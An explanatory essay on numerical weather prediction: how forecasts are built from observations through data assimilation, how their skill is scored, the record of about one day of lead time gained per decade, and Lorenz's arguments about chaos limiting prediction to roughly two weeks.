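# Weather forecasting as evidence on the limits of prediction: what computing power, data and machine learning have gained against chaos

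## How computers forecast the weather and how forecasts are scored

Numerical weather prediction forecasts the weather by computing the atmosphere's future state from an estimate of its present one. National weather services and a few international centres do this every day, and most public forecasts start from their output. Forecasters also check their predictions daily against what happened across the globe, and the scores they have kept for decades have risen steadily. But the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow. Theory and simulation have put the limit for forecasting a single day's weather at roughly two weeks, though some recent work disputes that figure. Weather is therefore a good test of how far more computing power, better measurements and cleverer methods can extend prediction in a chaotic system.

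*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, a 2015 review by Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, describes forecasting as an initial-value problem. In such a problem, equations describe how a system changes over time, and a solver needs only the system's starting state, called the initial conditions, to calculate its later states.

### From Bjerknes to the first computer forecast

The idea of calculating the weather from physical laws predates the computer. By about 1890 the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe had recognised that meteorology is the physics of fluids and heat applied to the air, and in 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes turned this idea into a plan for forecasting. Lynch (2010), in *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, describes the plan's two steps. The diagnostic step establishes the present state of the atmosphere from observations, and the prognostic step uses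 the laws of motion to calculate how that state changes. Bjerknes saw no way to carry out the plan.

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a forecast by hand and published the method in 1922. The calculated weather was unrealistic, and the arithmetic was too slow to be practical. Richardson hoped that people might some day "advance the computations faster than the weather advances" and called this a dream.

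In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, working with the mathematician John von Neumann, computed weather forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer funded by the US Army. Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*, reports that the work took 33 days and nights and produced four 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the computer roughly kept pace with the weather. These were hindcasts, forecasts made after the event for past dates. The model was heavily simplified and assumed that the density of air depends on pressure alone. The results were surprisingly good, which Yang attributes partly to luck, since that assumption suited the weather of the eastern United States better than, say, Britain's. The team thought that better handling of the punch-card input data could by itself halve the computing time.

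### From observations to an analysis

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states founded in 1975, still follows Bjerknes's two steps every day. In its *Forecaster User Guide*, "medium-range" means up to 15 days ahead.

Forecasting begins with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day, according to its *From space to forecast*, and about 60 million of them pass quality control and become available to the forecasting system. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply far fewer, but their readings help calibrate the satellites and capture local detail that satellites miss.

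These observations are far fewer than the values the model needs to start a forecast. The model divides the atmosphere into a grid with a spacing of about 9 kilometres. According to ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, this grid has 6,599,680 columns with 137 levels each, or roughly 900 million points. At every point the model needs at least a temperature, a water vapour content and two components of horizontal wind, so the starting state consists of more than 3.6 billion numbers. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on learning forecasts directly from observations, reports that ECMWF uses over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. The model therefore needs about 180 starting values for every observation. Neighbouring values are closely related, which helps in estimating the missing ones, but Dance (2025) is right that observations alone cannot describe the weather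 everywhere.

Data assimilation closes the gap by combining the new observations with a short forecast made from the previous cycle. The earlier forecast is a good first guess because it carries forward what older observations revealed. An invented example with a single number shows the principle. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10 °C at some point, with a typical error of 1 °C, and an instrument reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C. The best estimate x is the value that minimises a penalty for disagreeing with either:

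J(x) = (x − 10)² / 1² + (x − 12)² / 2²

The minimum is at 10.4 °C. This estimate is closer to the more reliable source, and if the two sources' errors are independent, its typical error is about 0.9 °C, smaller than that of either source.

ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does this for the whole atmosphere at once and over a period of time. According to ECMWF's history of the technique, the system starts from the earlier forecast's state at the beginning of a 12-hour window and runs the model through the window. It compares the result with each observation at the time the instrument made it, adjusts the starting state to reduce the total penalty, and repeats the process. Satellites mostly measure radiation, not temperature or wind, so the system also computes the radiation each instrument would receive from the model's atmosphere.

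Physics-based models and most learned weather models start from the analysis, which is the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Physics-based models step the equations of motion and heat forward in time. Learned models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state from the current one.

An analysis combines observations with a short model forecast, so it is not a pure measurement. ECMWF notes that when the forecast differs too much from the observations, the system cannot use them fully and sometimes cannot use them at all. A better model therefore also produces better initial conditions, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement in forecasts came from computing and how much from data.

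Forecasting centres upgrade their systems about once a year, so the quality of their archived analyses varies over time. To get a consistent record, scientists reprocess past decades of observations with one fixed system, producing a reanalysis. The most widely used is ECMWF's ERA5, which gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a 31-kilometre grid. Developers around the world have trained machine-learning weather models on it, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). Its successor, ERA6, will be released in phases, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues.

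### From an analysis to a forecast

With the analysis in hand, a physics-based model calculates how fast the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture are changing at each grid point, and moves everything forward by a short interval:

new state = old state + time step × rate of change

It then repeats the calculation from the new state. At ten minutes per step, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps. Real schemes are more elaborate than this formula, mainly so that they can take longer steps without becoming unstable, but they still compute each new state from earlier results, so an error in one step carries into the next.

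The rates of change come from well-established physics: Newton's laws for a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature. No one can solve these equations exactly, so computers approximate the solution on a grid. The grid creates another problem, because much of what matters in the atmosphere is smaller than a cell.

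Thunderstorms are the standard example of a process too small for the model's grid. Plumes of warm, moist air rise through the atmosphere, release heat and drop rain, and in the tropics they help to drive the wider circulation. A single plume can be much narrower than a 9-kilometre grid cell, for which the model holds only one temperature and one humidity at each level. The model cannot compute the plume directly, but it must still account for the plume's effects. Modellers therefore use parameterization, a formula that estimates the mean effect of the unresolved processes from the cell's average conditions. They treat turbulence, cloud droplets and the drag of small hills similarly. ECMWF's *Model Structure* attributes about 30% of the computing time of an older, 25-kilometre version of the model to such formulas.

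Some error is unavoidable here because two patches of sky can have the same average temperature and humidity while a storm breaks out in only one of them. A formula that uses only the averages gives the same result for both. A finer grid reduces this error, and at a spacing of about 1 kilometre a model can begin to compute the larger plumes directly.

### Where forecast errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the analysis never gives the initial conditions exactly, or because the model's equations on the grid are approximate. Chaos makes both kinds of error worse. A chaotic system has no randomness in its rules, so the same starting state always leads to the same outcome, but it amplifies small differences until two nearly identical starting states lead to quite different outcomes.

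Bauer and colleagues traced the source of one such failure, a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that put a large atmospheric wave in the wrong position over Europe. They followed the wave back to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce and the forecast of high-level winds had gone badly wrong within 24 hours. When they reran the forecast while holding that region close to the analysis, the error over Europe fell by about half. They interpret this as showing how far the influence of initial conditions reaches. That is probably right, but holding the region close to the analysis also suppresses the model's own errors there, so the experiment is better evidence of where the error began than of whether it came from the initial conditions or the model.

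### Measuring the error

To say how good a forecast was, one needs a variable, a measure and something to compare with.

Forecasts are usually scored on the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. Air pressure is about 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level and falls with altitude. It reaches 500 hPa at a height above 5 kilometres that varies by place and day. About half the mass of the atmosphere lies below that height. Outside the tropics, the wind at this level blows nearly along the lines of equal height, so a single map of heights shows the large-scale flow that carries highs, lows and fronts around the globe. The map is smooth because the level is above most mountains and away from friction at the ground. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on upper-air variables like this one because they define the large-scale flow. A US record of forecast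 errors at this level also goes back to 1955, which allows comparison over decades. However, a forecast can score well at 500 hPa and still miss weather at the ground, such as an afternoon downpour.

Root-mean-square error is the simplest measure. To calculate it, forecasters square the difference between forecast and analysis at every grid point, average the squares over the area, and take the square root. Squaring gives large misses extra weight.

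An error of 60 metres is hard to judge without a baseline. The usual baseline is climatology, the long-run statistics of weather for a place and season. Anyone can forecast the average for the date without a computer. Forecast skill means accuracy relative to such a baseline.

Anomaly correlation builds the baseline into the score. Subtract the climatological average from both the forecast and the analysis, and correlate the two maps of departures:

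r = Σ f′a′ / √(Σ f′² × Σ a′²)

Here f′ is the forecast departure at a grid point, a′ is the analysed departure, and the sums run over the region, weighted by area. Without the subtraction, seasonal variations would make the correlation misleadingly high (ECMWF, 2015), because a model would score higher simply for forecasting a colder January than July.

The two measures are closely linked. If the forecast has no overall bias and its weather varies as much as real weather, then RMSE² = 2A²(1 − r), where A is the typical size of the departures and also the error from always forecasting the average. The formula gives the following values.

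| Anomaly correlation | Error relative to a climatological forecast | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | High accuracy for the large-scale pattern |
| 0.6 | 89% | Customary limit of usefulness |
| 0.5 | 100% | No smaller error than climatology |
| 0 | 141% | No relation to the actual weather |

As the last row shows, a realistic model that has lost all information scores worse than a forecast of the average, because it still predicts strong highs and lows, but in the wrong places. For the same reason, smoothing out a forecast's highs and lows lowers its root-mean-square error without adding any information.

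The 0.6 threshold is a rule of thumb based on forecasters' experience. According to ECMWF, below this threshold the forecast positions of highs, lows and fronts have no value. A forecast that just meets it counts as "useful" even though, by the formula, its error is only 11% smaller than climatology's.

### How many days ahead

A forecast's lead time is the time between its starting moment and the moment it predicts. The forecast horizon is the lead time at which skill falls below a stated threshold. The invented scores below show how much the horizon depends on the choice of threshold.

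| Lead time (days) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly correlation | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 lengthens the forecasts' horizon from 6.5 to 8.8 days, even though the forecasts themselves are unchanged.

ECMWF's headline score uses a threshold of 0.8, while *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)*, a chart from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, plots the lead times for both 0.8 and 0.6. For rainfall and other variables, ECMWF uses different measures, with thresholds chosen to suit the range of interest, so a forecast horizon in days for rain can't be compared directly with one for 500 hPa height.

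A single ECMWF forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, while the average of an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions, reaches that level around day 10.

The measured forecast horizon also depends on the averaging period, because some weather patterns are easier to predict than others. In February 2010, the monthly average score for ECMWF's single forecast of the northern hemisphere stayed above 0.6 for the full ten days it covered, which Lynch reports as breaking the "ten-day barrier". The usual horizon at the time, by the same measure and threshold, was about eight days.

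## The record of about one day gained per decade

Weather forecasts are usually said to gain about one day of lead time per decade. Bauer and colleagues made this claim for forecasts 3 to 10 days ahead, meaning that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Their evidence is a chart of anomaly correlations for 500 hPa height since 1981 in both hemispheres outside the tropics. The claim is therefore about how accurately forecasts predict the large-scale flow in those regions on average, not local weather such as thunderstorms.

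*Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) made an earlier version of the claim, using root-mean-square error to compare forecasts from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. In the northern hemisphere, ECMWF's four-day and five-day forecasts in 2001 were about as accurate as its three-day and four-day forecasts, respectively, had been ten years earlier. Rabier's *50 years of ECMWF* later equated the seven-day forecast of 2020 with the five-day forecast of 2000, the same rate of improvement over two decades.

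Forecasts for the southern hemisphere improved much faster for a while, gaining a day in three years around the end of the 1990s. In the early 1980s they were almost two days behind those for the northern hemisphere, with a three-day forecast in the south only a little better than a five-day forecast in the north. By 2001 the gap had nearly closed, mainly because forecasters had better satellite data and better ways of using them. Because the south was catching up, its rate of improvement doesn't show how fast the best forecasts can improve.

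Averages can also hide changes in the worst forecasts, which matter a great deal to users. Simmons and Hollingsworth counted how many of ECMWF's five-day forecasts for Europe fell below the 0.6 limit of usefulness. The share fell from 36% in 1980–81, the first year of daily forecasting, to 19% in the year to August 1991 and 6% in the year to August 2001.

### Reading an error curve sideways

Forecasting centres often report progress as a percentage cut in error at a fixed lead time. For example, Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that five-day forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model have 40% less error than in 1985 for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 kilometres up.

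On a graph of forecast error against lead time, with one curve for the old system and one for the new, the 40% is the vertical gap between the curves at day 5. The gain in days is the horizontal gap, which is how much further ahead the new system can forecast before its error is as large as the old system's was at day 5.

This example uses the invented anomaly correlations from the previous section as the new system's scores. The formula given there converts them into errors, shown here as a percentage of the error of a climatological forecast.

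| Lead time (days) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the new system | 45% | 57% | 69% | 81% | 92% | 101% |

If the new system's error at day 5 is 45%, and that is 40% less than the old system's, the old error was about 75%. The new system's error reaches 75% at about day 7.4, so in this example a 40% cut in error gains about 2.4 days.

The same cut in error adds less time early in a forecast, when errors grow quickly in proportion to their size. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that small errors doubled in about a day and a half, and at that rate a 40% cut adds only about 1.1 days. Error growth slows later, because a forecast that has lost all its information can't get any worse, so each percentage point cut from the error adds more time.

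In the comparison of the northern winters of 1981 and 2001, forecast errors fell by about 60% at day 1, 50% at day 3 and 25% at day 10. The smaller reduction at day 10 can still represent as many days gained as the larger one at day 1, because the error curve is flatter at longer range. With errors doubling every day and a half, the 60% reduction at day 1 is equivalent to a gain of about two days over the two decades, which is again one day per decade.

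Comparisons with the early 1980s are also difficult because ECMWF's model at that time produced weather systems that were too weak, which made its root-mean-square error misleadingly low at long lead times. This probably partly explains why the ten-day errors of 1981 and 2001 were much closer together in summer than in winter.

### Upper air, surface temperature and rain

Forecasts of temperature 2 metres above the ground, the figure the public sees, have improved more slowly than forecasts of the flow above. Haiden puts the fall in their five-day error at 25% over 30 years, or about 1% a year compounded. The error at 850 hPa fell by 40% over about 40 years, or roughly 1.3% a year. The gap is smaller than the 25% and 40% totals suggest because they cover different lengths of time.

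One cause of the lag is that surface temperature depends partly on local conditions. In the US Midwest, errors at 850 hPa account for almost 60% of the variation in surface temperature errors at day 10, so a better forecast of the large-scale flow also improves the surface forecast. In Siberia, they account for almost none of the variation in the first days of a forecast. Cold, still air can settle there in a shallow layer near the ground with little connection to the air above, and models simulate such layers poorly. In 2025 the typical five-day error was 2.7 °C in the Midwest and 4.7 °C in Siberia.

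Forecasters usually check upper-air forecasts against the analysis but surface forecasts against weather stations, and a thermometer in a valley does not measure the average temperature of a 9-kilometre grid cell. Haiden and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why surface improvements look smaller. Suppose the mismatch stays at 1.5 °C while the forecast's own error falls by 40%, from 2.0 to 1.2 °C. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the measured error falls by only 23%, from 2.5 to 1.9 °C.

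In ECMWF's ensemble, the share of five-day surface temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

Rainfall forecasts have not improved at a single rate. Rodwell and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in NWP*, designed a score that sorts rainfall into categories based on each station's climate. By this score, ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for 3 to 9 days ahead gained about two days in 14 years, faster than one day per decade. Recent gains look smaller. According to Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, a major upgrade in November 2024 improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, but rainfall scores by only 0.5–1%. ECMWF's advisory committee, which represents its member states, thought that scores for heavy summer rain over Europe were starting to improve after being "relatively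 stagnant for some time".

### Telling progress from easy weather

Some years are easier to forecast than others, so a rising score may reflect a better system or just more predictable weather. To tell the two apart, ECMWF also forecasts the same weather with an old system that it no longer changes. If both scores rise together, the weather was probably easier to forecast, but if the new system's lead over the old one grows, the new system has improved.

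ECMWF needed this check after 2009, when its six-day scores for the northern hemisphere stopped rising for more than three years even though each new version of the system had done better in trials. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe and colleagues, 2013) compared the scores with those of the system behind ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5, which used a 2006 version of the model. The old system had also scored unusually well from mid-2009 to mid-2011. Pressure had stayed high over the Arctic and low further south for long periods, and large, persistent patterns of this kind are easier to predict. February 2010, when the forecasts broke the "ten-day barrier", fell in this period. The pause therefore began when scores were unusually high, and the newer system's lead over the old one kept growing throughout.

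The choice of measure made the pause look worse. Anomaly correlation rises when the forecast error shrinks, but also when the weather departs further from climatology. Thorpe and colleagues calculated that, at the values typical of the time, a one-point rise could come from a 1.7-metre cut in the error of 500 hPa height or, with no improvement in the forecast, from a 2.9-metre increase in the typical departure. Root-mean-square error kept falling for most of the supposed pause.

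From 2001 to early 2013, the current system gained about 7.5 points of anomaly correlation per decade, and the fixed system gained about 1.5. Thorpe and colleagues attribute most of the fixed system's gain to better observations, which both systems receive. The difference of about 6 points per decade is a fair estimate of the gain from changes to the model and data assimilation, but it understates total progress because it excludes the gain from better observations. Subtracting the fixed system's result is also an imperfect correction in unusual years, because a less accurate system's correlation changes more with the same change in the weather.

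Simmons and Hollingsworth had checked in another way whether errors fell because the weather was easier to forecast. They used the improvements ECMWF had measured in trials of each upgrade between late 1997 and late 2000 to calculate how far one-day errors should have fallen in daily use. The actual fall closely matched the calculation. In the northern hemisphere, errors fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in four years. Easier weather is unlikely to have produced such a close match.

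ERA5 is now the fixed system used for comparison. When ECMWF's rain scores began to fall in 2022, ERA5's scores fell too, which suggested that the weather had become harder to predict. Both have since recovered, and the current system's lead over ERA5 is close to its highest level so far.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* also relies on the comparison with ERA5 when it claims that 2025 brought the largest improvement in skill in over a decade. The improvement came from the November 2024 upgrade. Haiden and Chevallier call it the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The advisory committee was more cautious and compared it only with an upgrade "several years ago". Near the ground, much of the benefit came early in the forecast. ECMWF had begun to use daytime and night-time temperature readings from stations in its main analysis,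 and the ensemble's score for surface temperature in the northern winter improved by 11% at day 1 but only 2% at day 10.

Yet the upgrade barely shows in the score closest to the day-per-decade claim. Haiden and colleagues found no clear improvement in the lead time at which the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's single forecast drops to 0.8. They attribute this to variations in the weather, which mask the gain, and to the single forecast improving less than the ensemble.

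### Is the trend a straight line?

One day per decade describes the whole period well, but progress within it was uneven. Errors in one-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere fell through the 1980s, slowly in the early and mid-1990s, and then sharply. David Burridge, who directed ECMWF from 1991 to 2004, recalls in ECMWF's anniversary book (2025) that improvements had become small by the late 1980s and that some member states questioned the research programme. Major gains followed in 1997, when ECMWF introduced 4D-Var. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, also found that better initial conditions contributed substantially around 2000, but they attribute most of the gain over 30 years to model improvements.

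Whether progress is slowing depends partly on the unit. Anomaly correlation cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually slow even if forecasts keep gaining lead time at the same rate. ECMWF's six-day forecasts scored about 83% in 2013, and at 7.5 points per decade they would reach 100% within 23 years.

Rabier's comparison, measured in days, shows no slowdown up to 2020. Later years are harder to judge. A gain of one day per decade is only 2.4 hours per year, so one winter that is unusually easy or difficult to forecast can look like several years of progress or hide them. The flat single-forecast score in 2025 is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since root-mean-square errors at day 6 fell to their lowest level yet in both hemispheres.

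Equal gains in lead time may also have taken unequal effort from one decade to the next. As long as small errors grow by a constant factor each day, every extra day of lead time requires the same percentage cut in the starting error. If halving the error gains a day and a half, gaining another day and a half requires halving it again. Steady progress therefore requires ever smaller starting errors, and the graph does not show the effort needed to achieve them. Computing power, for example, has grown far faster than lead time.

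The steady trend also doesn't show whether a limit exists. At one day per decade, it would take another 50 to 60 years for ECMWF's single forecast to be useful two weeks ahead, so the trend so far is compatible with a limit at two weeks or a much later one.

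## How forecast errors grow and why precision buys limited time

Whether forecasting has a limit depends on how errors grow. The phrase "butterfly effect" covers two accounts of this growth, both from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 1963 paper, he described a system in which small errors keep doubling. In such a system, a more precise starting state always extends the forecast, though each extra day requires still more precision. In a 1969 paper, he argued that in a fluid like the atmosphere, each improvement adds less time than the one before, and that the total time gained is finite.

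The butterfly comes from the title of a 1972 talk, in which Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He was informally presenting his 1969 results, as Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, though popular accounts usually connect the butterfly with his 1963 paper.

### Errors that double at a steady rate

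Lorenz's 1963 model consists of three equations for three numbers, a drastic simplification of a fluid layer heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic because the products xz and xy make the effect of an error in one number depend on the values of the others.

Weather models contain products of the same kind. They represent advection, the transport of heat, moisture and momentum by the wind, which Lorenz (1975) considered the most important physical cause of unpredictability. An error of 1 metre per second in the forecast wind misplaces the air by about 86 kilometres after a day. The misplaced warm and cold air changes the pressure, the pressure changes the wind, and the error grows further.

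While an error is small, it grows on average by a constant factor per day. If it doubles every d days, an initial error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after a time

T = d × log₂(E / e)

This T is the forecast horizon. Suppose errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface double every two days and a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches 80 metres.

| Initial error | Doublings needed to reach 80 m | Forecast horizon |
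|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3 | 6 days |
| 7.1 m (29% less) | 3.5 | 7 days |
| 5 m (half) | 4 | 8 days |
| 1 m (a tenth) | 6.3 | 12.6 days |
| 2.4 mm | 15 | 30 days |

At this rate, halving the initial error always adds two days to the forecast, a tenfold cut adds 6.6 days, and adding one day requires a 29% cut. The formula sets no limit on forecast length, since T grows without bound as e approaches zero. But a month's forecast would require knowing the height of the 500 hPa surface to within a few millimetres everywhere on the globe.

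The doubling time in the formula is only an average. Palmer illustrates this with a ring of slightly different starting states in the 1963 model. The ring hardly grows from some parts of the model's range, stretches into a banana shape from others, and scatters so widely from others that the forecast is useless. Real weather varies in the same way, so some forecasts stay good for longer than others with the same initial error. The formula also assumes that errors double at a steady rate until they reach E, whereas the growth of real errors slows as they become large.

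Lorenz (1982) noted that the weather's failure to repeat itself is enough to show that it is unstable. If small differences did not grow, the atmosphere would follow its earlier course whenever it came very close to an earlier state, and the weather would settle into a cycle. This argument works equally well whether small differences double in two days or two months, so researchers mostly find the doubling time by running a weather model twice from slightly different starting states and measuring how fast the runs separate.

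### Errors that climb from small scales to large

The 1963 model does not distinguish between large and small features, so it cannot represent how a thunderstorm affects the cyclone around it. According to Palmer, Lorenz noted in the 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the turbulent eddies inside a cloud double faster still.

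Suppose an analysis gets everything right except the smallest eddies. The error in those eddies soon grows as large as that of a random guess, an upper bound that meteorologists call saturation. By then the error has spread to slightly larger eddies, which saturate in turn and disturb larger ones, until it reaches the highs and lows of the weather map. Getting a further range of small eddies right at the start delays this only by the time the error takes to spread through that range, which is short when the eddies are small.

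Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, retrace how Lorenz quantified this idea. He divided the flow into bands, each covering features half the size of those in the band above, and derived equations for the average error energy in each band. Once the error in a band had saturated, he held it constant and let it keep disturbing the other bands. The model gave a saturation time for each band, and the difference in saturation time between neighbouring bands shrank by a constant factor with each step down in size.

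A short derivation gives the same factor. It needs the energy spectrum E(k), which describes how the kinetic energy of the wind is divided among features of different sizes. The wavenumber k is the number of waves per unit of distance, so a large k means small features. Eddies of wavenumber k have a size of about 1/k and a typical speed of about √(kE(k)). A reasonable guess is that they spoil the next larger eddies in about the time they take to turn over once:

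delay ≈ size / speed ≈ 1 / √(k³E(k))

Leung and colleagues reach the same expression by noting that it is the only combination of k and E(k) with the units of time.

In three-dimensional turbulence, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3). Then k³E(k) is proportional to k^(4/3), and the delay to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of the features doubles k, which multiplies the delay by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If D is the delay for the largest features, the total is a geometric series:

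D × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = D / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 D

If D is five days, the total is 13.5 days, even for an initial error confined to infinitely small eddies.

If E(k) is instead proportional to k^(−3), k³E(k) is the same for all sizes, so every delay equals D and the sum has no bound. The table compares the two cases for D = 5 days.

| Largest features that start out wrong, relative to the largest weather systems | Horizon with a k^(−5/3) spectrum | Horizon with a k^(−3) spectrum |
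|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 1/4 | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 1/8 | 10.1 days | 15 days |
| 1/32 | 12.2 days | 25 days |
| 1/256 | 13.2 days | 40 days |
| 1/1,024 | 13.4 days | 50 days |
| None | No limit | No limit |

The last row differs sharply from the one above it because a deterministic system with a perfect start gives a perfect forecast, whereas with a k^(−5/3) spectrum any error, however small, keeps the horizon below 13.5 days. Palmer calls this a singular limit, meaning that the behaviour at exactly zero error differs from the behaviour as the error approaches zero.

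The rule that halving the error adds a fixed amount of time does not hold in the k^(−5/3) column. Small eddies hold little energy in such a flow, so halving the total wind error requires correctly capturing features one-eighth the size. Going from 1/4 to 1/32 in the table halves the error once and adds 4 days. The next halving, from 1/32 to 1/256, adds 1 day, and the one after that adds 6 hours. Each halving closes three quarters of the remaining gap to the limit.

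Lorenz's claim is therefore much stronger than the claim that the atmosphere is chaotic in the ordinary sense. In the 1969 abstract, which Palmer quotes, Lorenz proposed that two nearly identical states become as different as two chosen at random within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer calls this strict form of the butterfly effect the "real" butterfly effect.

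Palmer explains it with a simpler series. Suppose a model with 10-kilometre grid cells forecasts lows well for seven days, and each halving of the cells adds half as much time as the one before. The horizon then approaches a limit of 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. This illustrates the principle but greatly overstates the gain from the next halving, at 3.5 days. In Lorenz's scheme, the seven days are already the sum of all the delays between 10 kilometres and the size of a low. An error crosses the band just below 10 kilometres in hours at most, so correcting errors there could add only hours.

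### The spectrum of the real atmosphere

Measurements from commercial aircraft show both kinds of spectrum in the atmosphere. The energy follows roughly k^(−5/3) at wavelengths below about 400 kilometres and gradually changes to k^(−3) above that (Durran and Gingrich, 2014, *Atmospheric Predictability*). The k^(−3) range includes the synoptic scale, the scale of ordinary highs, lows and fronts.

Applying the rule for delays to this mixed spectrum still gives a finite total. If the largest features are 3,200 kilometres across, those of 3,200, 1,600 and 800 kilometres contribute one full delay D each. From 400 kilometres down the delays shrink, and together they add 2.7 D, for a total of 5.7 D. Perfect knowledge of all features 400 kilometres or smaller therefore accounts for less than half of the total. The k^(−3) range can lengthen the horizon but cannot remove the limit, because it ends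 after a few halvings of scale.

Lorenz's 1969 paper emphasised results for a single k^(−5/3) spectrum that extended through the synoptic scale, where observations favour k^(−3). It also used equations for two-dimensional flow, which naturally produce k^(−3). In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), Rotunno and Snyder describe this mismatch between equations and spectrum as the primary objection to Lorenz's model. They replaced his equations with simplified equations for a rotating fluid that do produce a k^(−5/3) spectrum, and errors spread to larger scales in much the same way. They concluded that error growth depends mainly on the spectrum and less on the choice of equations. This supports Lorenz's reasoning about small scales, but it does not justify using k^(−5/3) for highs and lows.

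The boundary case is also less clear than the derivation suggests. Lorenz extrapolated the k^(−3) result from shallower spectra rather than calculating it. When Leung and colleagues ran Lorenz's model for k^(−3), the delays shrank by about 3% with each halving of size, which gives a finite sum of about 29 D. In their full simulations of two-dimensional flow, the delays shrank by about 15%, for a sum of about 6.5 D. They could not explain the discrepancy. The simulations covered only four or five halvings in the relevant range, so they are weak evidence about an unbounded series. For the atmosphere the answer hardly matters, since its k^(−3) range is about as short as the simulated one.

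Error growth at the synoptic scale matters more. Lows draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and a small disturbance at the right scale can grow on that energy without further disturbance from smaller scales. Durran and Gingrich cite a 2004 study by Tribbia and Baumhefner in which small-scale errors mainly disturbed these unstable scales, where the errors then grew rapidly on their own. Error growth at the synoptic scale therefore looks more like the steady doubling in Lorenz's 1963 model.

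Craig and Selz describe the two kinds of growth as stages of one process in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*. A very small initial error grows first in the model's treatment of thunderstorms. The winds that spread out from the storms carry it into the surrounding flow, and the large-scale winds that circle highs and lows then amplify it. Errors as large as today's grow mainly through these large-scale winds from the start. Improvements to present analyses should therefore extend forecasts at nearly the rate given by the logarithmic formula, and the gains should diminish only once the errors are small enough for thunderstorms to dominate their growth.

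Not everyone accepts that errors generally spread from small scales to large. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows*, a 2001 paper, uses equations for frictionless two-dimensional flow to argue that interactions among many scales can make the largest motions more predictable. If this happens in the atmosphere, it is probably at the synoptic scale, where the flow is closest to two-dimensional. The paper's argument gives much less reason to doubt that errors grow rapidly in thunderstorms, which are thoroughly three-dimensional.

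### Do butterflies matter in practice?

Lorenz's argument assumes a starting state with errors only in its smallest features. Real analyses also contain slight errors in the large ones. Durran and Gingrich asked which of these errors does more harm, using Rotunno and Snyder's version of Lorenz's model with a smoother approach to saturation.

One run started with the smallest features completely wrong and everything else perfect. Another started with an error of the same absolute size in only the largest features, where it was tiny compared with the energy already there. After a brief initial period, the errors spread in nearly the same way in both runs. Getting the smallest features right gave almost no advantage, because the small error in the large-scale flow soon made them wrong too.

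An error of only about 2% in the winds at a wavelength of 400 kilometres is as large, in absolute terms, as getting every 4-kilometre feature completely wrong. This is because, with a k^(−5/3) spectrum, the energy density at 400 kilometres is about 2,150 times that at 4 kilometres, and energy is proportional to the square of wind speed. No observing system comes close to eliminating errors of 2%, so Durran and Gingrich conclude that these errors would far outweigh the influence of butterflies.

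When every scale was then given an error of 1% of its energy, errors in the smallest features still saturated quickly. After that, the error at each scale grew mostly from what was already there, rather than from errors spreading up from smaller scales.

Simulations of two winter storms on the US East Coast in 2010 looked much like this last case. Durran and Gingrich ran 100 forecasts of each storm, each 36 hours long, with a US Navy model on a 5-kilometre grid. The starting states differed most at the largest scales, and those differences grew substantially within the first six hours. The simple model, which tracks only 24 numbers, reproduced the growth surprisingly well from hour six onward. However, these results cover only two storms and short regional forecasts, and Durran and Gingrich think that errors spreading up from smaller scales probably remain the key factor in the eventual loss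 of large-scale predictability.

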